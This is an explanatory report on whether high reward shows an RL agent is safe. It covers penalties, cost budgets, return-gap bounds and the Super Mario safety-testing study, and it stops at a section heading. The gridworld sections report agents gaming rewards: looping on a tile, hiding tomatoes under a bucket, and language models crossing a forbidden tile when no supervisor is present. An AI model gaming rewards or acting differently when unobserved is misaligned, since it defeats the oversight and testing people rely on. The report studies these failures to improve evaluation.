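# Does high cumulative reward show that a trained reinforcement-learning agent is safe?

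## Reward, violations and the question

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training changes its behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Developers have applied the method to board games, video games, robots, communication networks and, more recently, language models, and they usually rank the resulting agents by total reward. Anyone deciding whether to use such an agent may therefore ask whether a high total reward shows that it is safe.

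In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) tested agents that play Super Mario Bros. and asked, in nearly the same words as this report, whether performance measured by reward "implies safety". The answer depends on what counts as unsafe, whether the reward already penalizes unsafe behavior, and what "implies" means.

### The basic terms

Suppose a robot carries parcels through hospital corridors and must not hit people. Every second, it has information about its position, its speed and the locations of the people its sensors detect. This information is the state. The robot then takes an action, such as driving forward, turning or braking, and ends up in a new state. The policy is the rule that picks the action in each state, or that gives each possible action a probability. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, so its designers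 can't check it just by reading it.

One trip from the loading dock to a ward is an episode. Suppose the developers set the reward at −1 for every second on the way and +100 on delivery. A trip of 40 seconds then earns 100 − 40 = 60. This total is the episode's return, also called its cumulative reward. People and doors move differently on each trip, so the same policy earns different returns. A published figure is therefore nearly always an average over many episodes, which estimates the expected return.

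Many training algorithms maximise a slightly different quantity, the discounted sum of rewards. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, … are successive rewards and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and with γ close to 1 distant rewards count almost in full. At γ = 0.99, the 40-second trip has a discounted return of about 34.5, compared with a plain sum of 60. Tappler and colleagues train their agents to maximise the discounted sum but test performance with the plain sum. Here, "return" on its own means the plain sum.

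Training the robot may take many thousands of trips, and developers save copies of its policy, called checkpoints, along the way. The checkpoints saved after 10,000 trips and after 50,000 trips are different policies, each with its own return and safety record.

Reward became the usual measure of an agent's performance partly because training already maximises it, and partly because influential public test environments, such as the Atari games of the Arcade Learning Environment, use the game score as the reward. There is also a theoretical reason. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) cites the "reward hypothesis" of the textbook writers Sutton and Barto, which holds that reward functions can describe everything people mean by goals and purposes. If that is right, some reward function could in principle express safety too, but the one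 in use may not.

### Violations and how to count them

A violation is an event that breaks a stated safety requirement. For the delivery robot, it is any contact with a person. Tappler and colleagues define a violation as entering any of a set of unsafe states, which also ends the episode. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot systems that act on camera images and written instructions, defines violations by the agent's actions, such as touching a forbidden object, entering a restricted zone or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit.

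Under both definitions, someone must first state the requirement. A robot that never touches anyone but regularly blocks a fire door does not violate the requirement above. Ray and colleagues list several broader notions of safety that researchers have proposed, including agreement with human preferences, the absence of side effects, and the ability to get back from any state the agent enters. They do not accept the last as a general standard because it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. A stated requirement is narrower than any of these notions, but an evaluator can count how often an agent violates it.

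The usual measure is the violation rate, the share of episodes that contain at least one violation. If the robot makes 1,000 trips and touches someone on 12 of them, its violation rate is 1.2%. A trip with three contacts counts the same as a trip with one.

The violation rate depends on which episodes are counted. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) counts violating episodes during training, so its rate includes the agent's unskilled early attempts. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses separate evaluation episodes, 100 by default. A hospital that buys a fully trained robot needs the evaluation rate. If the robot learns on the wards, people there have reason to ask for the training rate too.

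An agent can also have a low violation rate because it does nothing. A delivery robot that never leaves its dock hits nobody but makes no deliveries. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* therefore treats the task success rate as a necessary check on the safety figures. The violation rate supplements the return but cannot replace it.

### A penalty in the reward, or a separate cost

Developers can bring a safety requirement into training in two ways. The simpler one is a penalty, a fixed negative reward for each violation.

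Suppose a robot has two routes. The main corridor takes 20 seconds but is crowded, and on one trip in ten the robot touches somebody once. The service corridor takes 40 seconds and is empty. Without a penalty for contact, the robot earns 80 in the main corridor and 60 in the service corridor. With a penalty of 50 per contact, it still earns an average of 80 − 0.1 × 50 = 75 in the main corridor, so training favours that route, and a robot that sometimes touches people gets a higher return than one that never does. The service corridor has the higher average return only if the penalty is above 200.

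To arrive at 200, the developers would have to know the rate of one contact in ten trips, which they learn only by letting the robot drive. Ray and colleagues make the general objection that nobody can translate a desired level of safety into the correct penalty and check the result before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may fail to learn anything, as when a robot bumps into people a few times and then stays at the dock. Discounting complicates the choice further, because at γ = 0.99 a penalty in the fortieth second of a trip has only about two thirds of its nominal weight as valued at the start of the trip.

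OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments for safe training, illustrates two ways to set the penalty for unsafe behavior. In its example, a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the fare is high enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly. The alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate at the start and adjust the fine during training until the car meets it.

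This alternative needs a second number beside the reward. The cost adds up unsafe conduct over an episode, and the cost budget, d, is the most that the developers will accept. For the delivery robot, the cost could be 1 for each contact and 0 otherwise. The mathematical framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, on the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The constrained version adds the cost and the budget. With R for an episode's return and C for its total cost, the task is to find the policy that does the following:

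maximise E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form, with undiscounted sums over episodes of limited length. Bista discounts both sums and allows for several costs, each with its own budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the constrained approach as a prevalent one, although researchers write the constraint in many different ways.

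A common way to solve the problem is to turn the budget back into a penalty, this time an adjustable one. The algorithm maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), where λ is the current penalty per unit of cost. After each round of training, it compares the measured cost with the budget. It raises λ if the cost is too high and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is below the budget. Bista warns that the agent may still exceed the budget during training while λ is adjusting.

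A budget above zero does not rule them out afterwards either. A budget of d = 0.02 allows an average of two contacts per hundred trips. If the two corridors are the only options, the best policy under this budget sends the robot through the main corridor on one trip in five, chosen at random. Its expected cost is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, exactly the budget, and its expected return is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64, compared with 60 for always using the empty corridor. Maximising the return therefore uses up the whole budget, and the robot hits somebody on 2% of its trips. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a positive budget lets a policy incur some cost.

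In the technical literature, "safe" can describe a policy's average cost. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), for example, defines a policy as safe if its expected cost is below the threshold. A robot with one contact on 2% of its trips has an expected cost of 0.02, and so does a robot with twenty contacts on 0.1% of its trips, even though the first robot's violation rate is 20 times as high. If the threshold is exactly zero, violations must have probability zero, because costs are never negative.

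Some evaluators count an episode as violating only when its cost exceeds the budget. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* measures severity as well as the violation rate, by averaging the excess over the budget across the episodes that exceed it. Ray and colleagues also mention stricter constraints, including a limit on the probability that an episode's total cost reaches a given level, and a separate limit for every state.

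What a reported return contains depends on whether safety violations are penalised within the reward or recorded as a separate cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes a benchmark, Safety Gymnasium, with navigation tasks much like the delivery example. The robot earns reward for moving towards its goal and for reaching it, while contact with hazards adds to a separate cost, so the return includes no deduction for contacts. In *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, the training score combines the task result with a safety penalty. Someone who has only a return figure should first find out whether it includes such a penalty.

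Critics of the constrained approach point out that developers can specify the cost as badly as the reward, so using a separate cost does not remove the risk of misspecification. Ray and colleagues reply that methods that learn what people want from human data can learn cost functions as well as reward functions. They also conjecture that prohibitions are easier to reuse across tasks. For example, a robot that assembles different products would need a different reward for each one but could keep the same cost for striking a person.

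### Three claims behind one sentence

"High reward implies safety" can be a guarantee about a single agent, such as "because this robot's return is at least X, its violation rate is at most Y." Supporting it requires an argument about the task and its reward function that shows how much return an episode with a violation must lose. Testing the robot and counting its contacts may well show that it is safe, but then the evidence is the count rather than the return.

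The claim that high reward shows safety can also be read as a ranking rule: of two agents trained for the same task, the one with the higher return is safer. Such a rule would help a developer choose among checkpoints. Testing it requires returns and violation rates for both agents under the same conditions, and establishing it as a general rule requires many such pairs. A single pair in the wrong order shows that the rule has exceptions. Bista gives an exercise of this kind, in which one policy has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, the other has a return of 70 and a cost of 5, and the cost budget is 8. Ordinary training would select the first policy, but only the second stays within the budget.

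Finally, the sentence can describe a correlation across many agents, in which those with higher returns tend to have lower violation rates. The evidence is a sample of agents, so the result depends on which agents are in it. The usual measure is the Pearson coefficient, which runs from −1 (as one quantity rises, the other falls along a straight line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise together along a straight line).

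The agent with the highest reward can be unsafe even when reward and safety are strongly correlated across agents. The figures below are invented for five versions of the delivery robot.

| Robot | Average return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60% |
| B | 20 | 50% |
| C | 40 | 30% |
| D | 50 | 15% |
| E | 60 | 20% |

The coefficient is about −0.96, close to the strongest possible value. Yet robot E, which has the highest return, hits somebody on one trip in five, and robot D is safer with a lower return. The coefficient does not depend on the general level of the violation rates, so it would be the same if every rate in the table were 20 percentage points higher. Even a perfect correlation therefore cannot establish that a particular agent has few violations.

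Even if robots with higher reward were reliably safer than those with lower reward, the highest-scoring robot could still be unsafe. Without robot E, the order in the table is perfect, but the best remaining robot still hits somebody on 15% of its trips. Conversely, high reward could guarantee that a robot is safe without showing which of two robots is safer. Both may have violation rates below 0.1%, and the one with the lower return may be slightly safer.

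The claim that matters depends on the decision. A developer with forty checkpoints and time to test five could reasonably use a correlation between reward and safety to choose which to test first. A hospital about to let robot E onto its wards needs a guarantee, or a direct count of the robot's contacts with people.

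## What a high return can prove about safety

A high return can guarantee a low violation rate if every violation reduces the return enough. The reward function determines the size of this reduction, so an evaluator can calculate it before testing the agent. The calculation uses M, the highest return any episode can reach, and the return gap D, the smallest amount by which an episode with a violation falls short of M. J is the agent's mean return.

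### The return gap

Suppose that a share p of the agent's episodes contain a violation. Each of these returns at most M − D, and each of the others returns at most M. The mean therefore satisfies

J ≤ (1 − p)M + p(M − D) = M − pD.

If D is above zero, it follows that

p ≤ (M − J)/D.

Suppose an agent has a mean return of 98 in a task where the maximum is 100. If every episode with a violation earns at least 200 points less than the maximum, at most 2/200 = 1% of the agent's episodes contain one. If the difference may be as small as 20 points, the limit rises to 10%. If an episode with a violation can still earn the full 100 points, no return sets any limit on the violation rate.

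A low return, however, is no evidence of violations. With the penalty of 50 per contact, the delivery robot's best trip still earns 80. A robot that always uses the crowded corridor averages 75, so the bound on its violation rate is 5/50 = 10%, which is also the true rate. A robot that always uses the empty corridor averages 60 and never touches anyone, yet its bound is 20/50 = 40%. The second bound is too high because the mean return does not distinguish points lost to slowness from points lost to contacts.

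M and D have to hold for every possible episode, which is hard to establish in a large environment. If some trips are longer than others, M comes from the shortest, so even a perfect robot averages less than M. J is also estimated from a limited number of episodes. If the true mean in the first example could be 97 rather than 98, the limit at D = 200 rises to 1.5%. An evaluator who can watch the episodes will learn more by counting violations. The bound is useful to someone who has only the reward function and a reported return.

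Even when a reward covers safety fully, an unsafe episode can score almost as well as a safe one. Consider a balancing task that gives one point per step for up to 500 steps and ends when the agent falls. Every fall lowers the return, but a fall at step 480 lowers it by only 20 points, so an agent that falls there in 5% of episodes and completes the rest still averages 499 (0.95 × 500 + 0.05 × 480). A fall at step 499 lowers the return by just one point. D, the smallest drop in return from a fall, is therefore 1, and the bound on the share of episodes that end in a fall is 100%. An agent that falls at step 499 in every episode also averages 499. A 100-point penalty for falling would raise D to 101 and bring the bound just below 1%.

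Simulated walking tasks often include a constant payment of this kind, called an alive bonus. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) removed it from three standard tasks in which a robot must not fall over, so that the task reward would not implicitly include the safety requirement. Two agents with the same reported return on walking tasks of the same name may therefore have trained on rewards with different gaps.

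### When a violation pays

Some tasks have a reward conflict, meaning that an agent can earn the highest return only by breaking the rules. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, builds such tasks for language-model agents and requires that each can also be completed without breaking the rules. A reward conflict can arise even when the reward measures the work accurately. For example, an agent with a limited number of calls to an outside service may produce more genuine output by exceeding the limit, and it will then earn more from a reward that counts output correctly.

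Suppose the hospital closes the main corridor to robots, but nothing physically keeps them out. A trip through the closed corridor earns 80, and the best permitted trip earns 60. The highest-earning trip now breaks the rule, so D = 0 and a high return cannot show that the robot obeys it. A high return can instead show that the robot breaks the rule, because permitted trips earn at most 60 and forbidden ones at most 80. This means J ≤ 60(1 − p) + 80p, so p ≥ (J − 60)/20. A mean return of 75 proves that the robot uses the closed corridor on at least 75% of its trips. Shen applies similar reasoning to single runs, certifying a violation as profitable only if its reward exceeds the best compliant reward or a proven upper limit on that reward.

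A penalty can remove the conflict if it is large enough. It leaves compliant returns alone and lowers every violating return, so the best compliant policy becomes optimal exactly when

penalty > best violating return − best compliant return.

For the closed corridor, the penalty must exceed 80 − 60 = 20, because at exactly 20 the two routes tie. This form of the condition assumes that the agent's choice determines whether a violation happens. In the crowded corridor, contact happened on only one trip in ten, so the average penalty per trip was a tenth of the nominal penalty, and the nominal penalty had to exceed 200.

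The condition concerns only the optimal policy, which the trained agent may not have reached. With a penalty of 25, a forbidden trip earns 55 and the best permitted trip earns 60, so M = 60 and D = 5. A robot with a mean return of 59 looks close to optimal, yet it could be using the closed corridor on 20% of its trips. A penalty of 120 raises D to 100, and the same mean return then limits forbidden trips to 1% of the total. How far the penalty exceeds the threshold therefore matters as much as whether it does.

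### Penalties that arrive late

Discounting reduces the weight of a penalty C that is k steps away to γᵏC. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. One extra point now therefore outweighs a penalty of 100 that comes 500 steps later, so training would favour the violation even though it lowers the plain return by 99 points. The bound above still holds if J, M and D are all plain sums. If a developer reports discounted returns, the evaluator has to discount M and D as well, and D may then be close to zero.

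The delay matters because danger often begins well before the violation. Thomas and colleagues use the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop. They call such a state irrecoverable and assume that a violation always follows within some number of steps, H*. After a violation, the agent stays in the unsafe state and receives −C at every step. An unsafe action can then earn at most the highest step reward, r_max, for H* steps, followed by −C forever. A safe action leads to at least the lowest step reward, r_min, forever. Safe actions are always better if

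C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

With step rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed about 0.11 when H* is 10, 1.7 when it is 100, and 151 when it is 500. Because the agent incurs C at every later step, each value is equivalent to a one-time penalty 100 times as large.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) derive a similar threshold and work it out for a robot on a shelf. They deliberately use a perverse reward, which is positive while the robot falls and negative while it is on the shelf. With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and a discounting time scale of 1, their formula requires a penalty of about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and about 295 if it takes five. They recommend penalizing the earliest event in a chain that leads to failure, which here means penalizing the robot for leaving the shelf rather than for hitting the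 floor.

The penalty that training needs also depends on the task reward. In a second example, Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If the reward is 1 at the stable target position and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty is enough. Giving a reward of 1 anywhere near the target, whatever the satellite's speed, raises the necessary penalty to 111, because the satellite can then collect reward while already moving too fast to avoid failure. Developers often add intermediate rewards like this to speed up learning, and a penalty that was large enough before may then be too small.

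### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of check to rewards that researchers had actually used. They compared a car that completes its trip, a car that crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked. Set the return of the parked car at 0, of the completed trip at G and of the crash at −C. If the car crashes on a share q of its trips, driving has an average return of (1 − q)G − qC. This equals the return of the parked car when

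q = G/(G + C).

Driving has a higher mean return than staying parked only below that crash rate. To make the limit one crash in 1,000 trips, C must be 999 times G. The formula is also a case of the earlier bound, with M = G, D = G + C and a mean return of 0. A mean return better than a parked car's therefore shows only that the crash rate is below G/(G + C).

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 publications, examined ten of them in detail and could compare the car that crashed halfway with the parked car for nine. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashed car a higher return. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would still earn a higher return by driving than by parking.

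These figures are rough. Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk driver's record by applying a 37-fold increase in risk to the rate of police-reported collisions for that age group. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, which they say nobody should judge by road standards. They also used undiscounted returns, although nearly all the papers trained with discounting. The figures describe which crash rates would be acceptable under each reward, not how often the trained cars crashed. Even so, the gap is 2,000-fold, so the estimates could be far off without closing it.

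Designers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties low. A car that faces a severe penalty while it still drives badly may stop driving, like the delivery robot that stays at its dock, and so stop improving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. An evaluator would then have to use the final reward function, because the smaller penalty early in training produces a smaller gap in return.

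Evaluators may lack the information to make this calculation. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers in detail, and only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and step length. They got the missing details for the others by writing to the authors. All eight research teams that explained how they had designed their reward had adjusted it by trial and error until the trained car behaved satisfactorily.

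### A score hidden from the agent

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) was an early attempt to measure the difference between reward and intended behaviour directly. It introduced nine tasks on grids of at most ten by ten cells. Each task has a reward function, which the agent receives reward from, and a performance function, which scores how well the agent does what the designers want. The agent never observes the performance function.

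In the boat race, the agent should sail clockwise around a track and earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can earn just as much by moving back and forth over one tile, so the return gap is zero. The performance function measures net progress around the track, so it gives the two behaviors different scores. In the absent-supervisor task, a short route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The agent loses 30 points for crossing it if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes, and nothing otherwise. The performance function deducts the 30 points in both cases. When the supervisor is away, the task contains a reward conflict because the short route earns more than the permitted detour.

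Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each task. Both achieved high reward but performed poorly in these two tasks and in two others. In one of the other two, the agent pushed a box into a position from which it could not move the box back. In the second, it put a bucket over its head so that dried-out tomato plants appeared watered.

Leike and colleagues concede that it can seem unfair to score an agent on a function it never observes. They answer that real rewards often leave out part of what the designers want. Fairness to the agent also matters little to someone deciding whether to use it. The stronger reservation is that the designers chose these tasks to produce a mismatch between the reward and the performance function, so the results show that one can occur but not how common it is. In four of the suite's other tasks, the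 two functions are identical. Even there, the final return doesn't show what the agent did during training. In one of these tasks, both algorithms learned to reach a goal on an island but stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the grids to text and ran four language models on them without further training and without explaining the goals or rewards. The table gives mean scores over 100 episodes. "Observed" is the ordinary reward and "hidden" is the performance function.

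| Model | Absent supervisor, observed | Absent supervisor, hidden | Tomatoes, observed | Tomatoes, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 | 5.39 | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 | 0.41 | 10.72 | 3.64 |

The highest observed reward does not indicate a safe agent in either the absent-supervisor task or the tomato task. In the absent-supervisor task, observed reward ranks the four models in the same order as hidden reward, but the best model still loses 14.7 points to the hidden deduction. That is about what it would lose by crossing the forbidden tile once in every unsupervised episode. In the tomato task, hidden reward ranks the models in exactly the reverse order, although three of the four hidden scores are close together.

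In the boat race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. Çağatan and Zhao also trained two smaller models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the same task. These models settled on moving back and forth, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this mainly to a lack of exploration, because the models never tried a full lap. But that can't be the whole explanation if laps and back-and-forth moves earn the same observed reward, as they do in the original design, because the reward would then give a model that discovered the lap no reason to prefer it.

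### Whether one number can express safety

In all these cases, a different reward might have helped. Researchers disagree about whether every safety requirement can be expressed as a reward, and the mathematical results seem at first to contradict each other.

Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty for failure is enough to make optimal policies avoid failure wherever possible. Their proof uses the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. Above a certain penalty, every optimal policy keeps an agent that starts in the kernel inside it, and collects as much task reward as any policy that never fails. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory, but in practice a very large penalty may hinder exploration. Thomas and colleagues report a similar result.

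*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple task that no fixed set of reward weights can solve. An agent moves between a base and two regions, and must pass through the base to get from one region to the other. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

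One could try to produce this behaviour with a single reward of 1 per step at the base, λ₁ in one region and λ₂ in the other. If both weights are below 1, an agent following the best policy spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever under the best policy. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to choose the right one.

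The delivery robot has the same difficulty when the developers tolerate a few contacts. With a budget of two contacts per hundred trips, the best policy used the crowded corridor on one trip in five. No penalty value makes that policy better than all the others. The crowded corridor is always better if the penalty is below 200, and the empty one is always better if it is above 200. At exactly 200, both corridors earn an average of 60, and so does every mixture of them, so a mean return of 60 is compatible with any violation rate from 0 to 10%.

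Massiani and colleagues reconcile the two results by separating zero tolerance from a positive risk budget. If the agent must never fail, the penalty only has to make every unsafe action worse than the safe alternatives. If some failures are acceptable, the best policy may have to mix safe and unsafe actions in a particular proportion, and a fixed penalty cannot determine that proportion. This is consistent with strong duality, a standard theorem that guarantees a penalty at which the best penalized value equals the best return within the risk budget. Other policies, including some that exceed the budget, may reach the same penalized value.

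Besides zero tolerance for failure, both proofs assume that some policy never fails and that, once failure becomes unavoidable, it happens within a limited time. They also assume that each action has only one possible outcome, which isn't true of walking through a crowded corridor. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to random disturbances if some policy can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. If no such policy exists, they recommend limiting risk instead and expect penalties to do harm.

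A reward can express more if the agent keeps a record of its past. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give each region a weight, include the weights in the state, and keep updating them while the agent runs. A region's weight rises as the agent falls behind its minimum share there, which makes the policy send the agent to that region. In a simulation with four regions and minimum shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 runs met every requirement. For cost budgets, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that tracks the remaining budget and imposes an infinite penalty once the agent exceeds it. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) tested a record and a penalty separately. In its grid task, the agent met the constraint and performed well only with both. In a driving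 task, the record alone produced a safe but overly cautious policy.

The theorems on penalties also concern exact optimal policies. A neural network can only approximate the value of each state, and an error about safe states can affect its estimates for unsafe ones. The proof by Massiani and colleagues then no longer applies, and they leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in that case.

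## Testing agents in dangerous situations: the Super Mario Bros. study

When the return gap is small or unknown, an evaluator has to count violations directly. Ordinary episodes reveal violations slowly, because a well-trained agent takes much the same path every time and rarely meets the situations in which it would fail. In Super Mario Bros., the player guides Mario from left to right past pits and enemies, and the violation is losing a life. Tappler and colleagues searched a level of the game for dangerous points, placed each agent there and recorded whether it survived. They also recorded the reward, so readers can compare reward and safety across agents.

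### Finding the dangerous points

A simple program, not the trained agents, searches for dangerous points by playing the level with depth-first search. It tries one action after another until Mario finishes the level or loses a life. After a death, it backtracks to the last state with an untried action and tries that action. If every action from a state ends in death, it abandons that state and goes back further. The search produces one complete run through the level, called the reference trace, which need not be fast.

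Suppose Mario runs at a pit and jumps too late. He is still alive in the air, but no action can save him. Thomas and colleagues call such a state irrecoverable. The search goes back until it reaches a state from which a jump clears the pit. This is a boundary state, where Mario can still survive but at least one action can take him to an irrecoverable state. The search records only the boundary states on the reference trace, so dangerous places elsewhere in the level remain untested.

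The same action in the same state can have different outcomes, so the program has to repeat it. If an outcome has probability p, the chance of missing it in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − c, where c is the desired confidence, gives

n = log(1 − c)/log(1 − p).

In Tappler and colleagues' example, the rarest outcome has a probability of 0.1 and the desired confidence is 90%. The formula gives 21.9, so the program tries every action 22 times in every state. The 90% confidence applies to a single outcome of a single action, so the chance of missing at least one outcome somewhere in a whole level is higher.

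### Placing the agent in danger

Each test replays the opening actions of the reference trace until Mario reaches the chosen point. The agent then takes over for 40 steps. It fails the test if it loses a life in that time and passes otherwise. Tappler and colleagues built three kinds of test suite around the boundary states:

- The simple suite has one test for each boundary state.
- The interval suite adds starting points a few steps before and after each boundary state, still on the reference trace. Software testers do the same with ordinary programs, where they check values at a limit and just to either side of it. An interval of two steps gives five tests for each boundary state.
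- The action-coverage suite goes back k steps from each boundary state and plays every possible sequence of k actions before the agent takes over. With two available actions and k = 2, this gives four tests for each boundary state. With larger action sets the number grows quickly.

A failure in the simple or interval suite normally points to a fault in the agent, because the reference trace shows that a player can get through from the same point. Failures in the action-coverage suite are harder to interpret, because some of its sequences may leave Mario in a state where any agent would fail.

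They ran each test ten times and calculated the share of failures. Ten runs can miss a moderately rare failure. By the formula above, an agent with a 10% chance of dying in each run has a 35% chance of surviving all ten.

The fail rate differs from the violation rate in ordinary play because every test begins close to danger. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of starting points matters. It compares five fuzz testers, programs that automatically generate many test cases, with plain random testing, each run on the same agents for 12 hours. Depending on the method, the number of distinct crashes per 100 tests ranged from 1.0 to 5.6 for a simulated walking robot and from 3.8 to 15.2 for a simulated car. A fail rate can therefore rank agents that took the same tests, but it does not predict how often any of them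 will fail in use.

### The agents and their reward

Tappler and colleagues took their agent from a public programming tutorial. It receives the last four screen images and uses a neural network to estimate the discounted reward that each action will bring. They trained versions with three action sets:

- "2-moves" can only run fast to the right and jump to the right.
- "Basic" can also run slowly to the right and to the left.
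- "Right-complex" cannot run left, but it can press up and down. It has the largest action set.

The researchers tested the agents after 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 training episodes. They stopped training at 80,000 because the last 40,000 episodes had brought little improvement. Training took several days on a computing cluster, while the search for the reference trace took a few minutes on a laptop.

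The agent earns up to 5 points per step for moving right, loses points for time spent, and loses 25 points for each life lost. The discount factor is 0.9, so distant deaths have almost no effect on training. A death 10 steps ahead counts as a loss of 25 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 8.7 points, and one 40 steps ahead as about 0.4. At 16 or more steps ahead, the discounted penalty is smaller than the 5 points the agent can earn immediately from one step of fast running.

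Death also ends the episode, so the agent loses the reward for any further progress. But at this discount factor, even running at full speed forever is worth only 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 points. A death therefore reduces the agent's return by at most about 75 points when it happens. Discounting shrinks that loss to 26 points when the death is 10 steps away and 1.1 points when it is 40 steps away. The 40-step tests thus extend about as far ahead as the training reward gave the agents any incentive to look.

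The plain return has the same weakness here as in the balancing task, where a late fall reduced it by almost nothing. A death just before the end of the level reduces the return by little more than the 25-point penalty, which is roughly what the agent gains in five or six steps of fast running.

### How reward and safety compared

With every suite, Tappler and colleagues found violations by every agent trained for 80,000 episodes. On the simple suite, 2-moves failed 10% of the tests, the lowest rate of the three agents, and right-complex failed about 38%, the highest. Right-complex did best at the early boundary states, which the agents had met most often in training. The interval suite revealed failures at the third and fourth boundary states that the simple suite had missed, so an agent can pass at the critical point and still fail a few steps to either side of it.

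The relation between safety and reward changed with training. On the simple suite, the basic agent was the safest after 20,000 episodes, even though it earned the lowest reward. After 80,000 episodes, the 2-moves agent was the safest and also earned the highest reward. Choosing the agent with the highest reward would therefore have selected the safest one at the later stage but not at the earlier one.

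Tappler and colleagues also calculated a correlation between fail rate and mean reward over all agents, all suites and four stages of training, although they name only three training lengths. The coefficient was −0.7, and they conclude that "high reward often implies low fail frequency". A coefficient of this size allows for exceptions like the one at 20,000 episodes. They also suggest that the penalty of 25 may have been too small to make right-complex behave safely.

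The rewards in this comparison come from the safety tests themselves, so part of the correlation is built into the measurement. A death subtracts 25 points and ends the test, so an agent that dies more often collects less reward even if it otherwise plays equally well. An agent with a 38% fail rate loses an average of 0.28 × 25 = 7 more points per test to this penalty than an agent with a 10% fail rate, not counting lost progress. Developers normally report the return from complete episodes played from the start of the level, which may be less closely related to the fail rate.

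A separate test measured the agents' performance from unfamiliar positions. Tappler and colleagues produced a varied set of runs by fuzzing, which meant repeatedly altering the actions of the reference trace and favouring versions that earned more reward or reached new states. They then replayed the first 20, 40, 60 or more steps of such a run, let the agent finish the level, and compared its total reward with that of the original run. After 20,000 episodes, no agent came close to the original run's reward. After 80,000, only the 2-moves agent beat it from early positions, and the basic agent had improved little. Tappler and colleagues attribute the basic agent's poor result to its ability to move left, which greatly increases the number of situations it can reach.

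### Why the safest early agent earned the least

Tappler and colleagues do not explain the reversal at 20,000 episodes. A plausible explanation, which they did not test, is that the basic agent hardly moved forward. A test only requires Mario to stay alive for 40 steps, so an agent that stays in front of a pit or runs back the way it came passes while earning almost no reward.

The action sets fit this explanation. Basic is the only agent that can run left. The 2-moves agent can only run or jump to the right, so it soon meets the next obstacle and must get past it to pass the test. Learning to get past obstacles both earns it reward and keeps it alive. This would explain why reward and safety agree at 80,000 episodes but disagree at 20,000. The pattern could also be due to chance, since there were only three agents at each stage.

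An evaluator could settle the question by recording how far each agent travels during a test. The evaluator could also count a lack of progress as a failure. In their driving task, Kang and colleagues count a test as a crash if the car collides or does not reach its destination within 200 steps. A stationary car then fails, but the fail rate no longer measures only safety.

### A relatively heavier penalty, and a harder level

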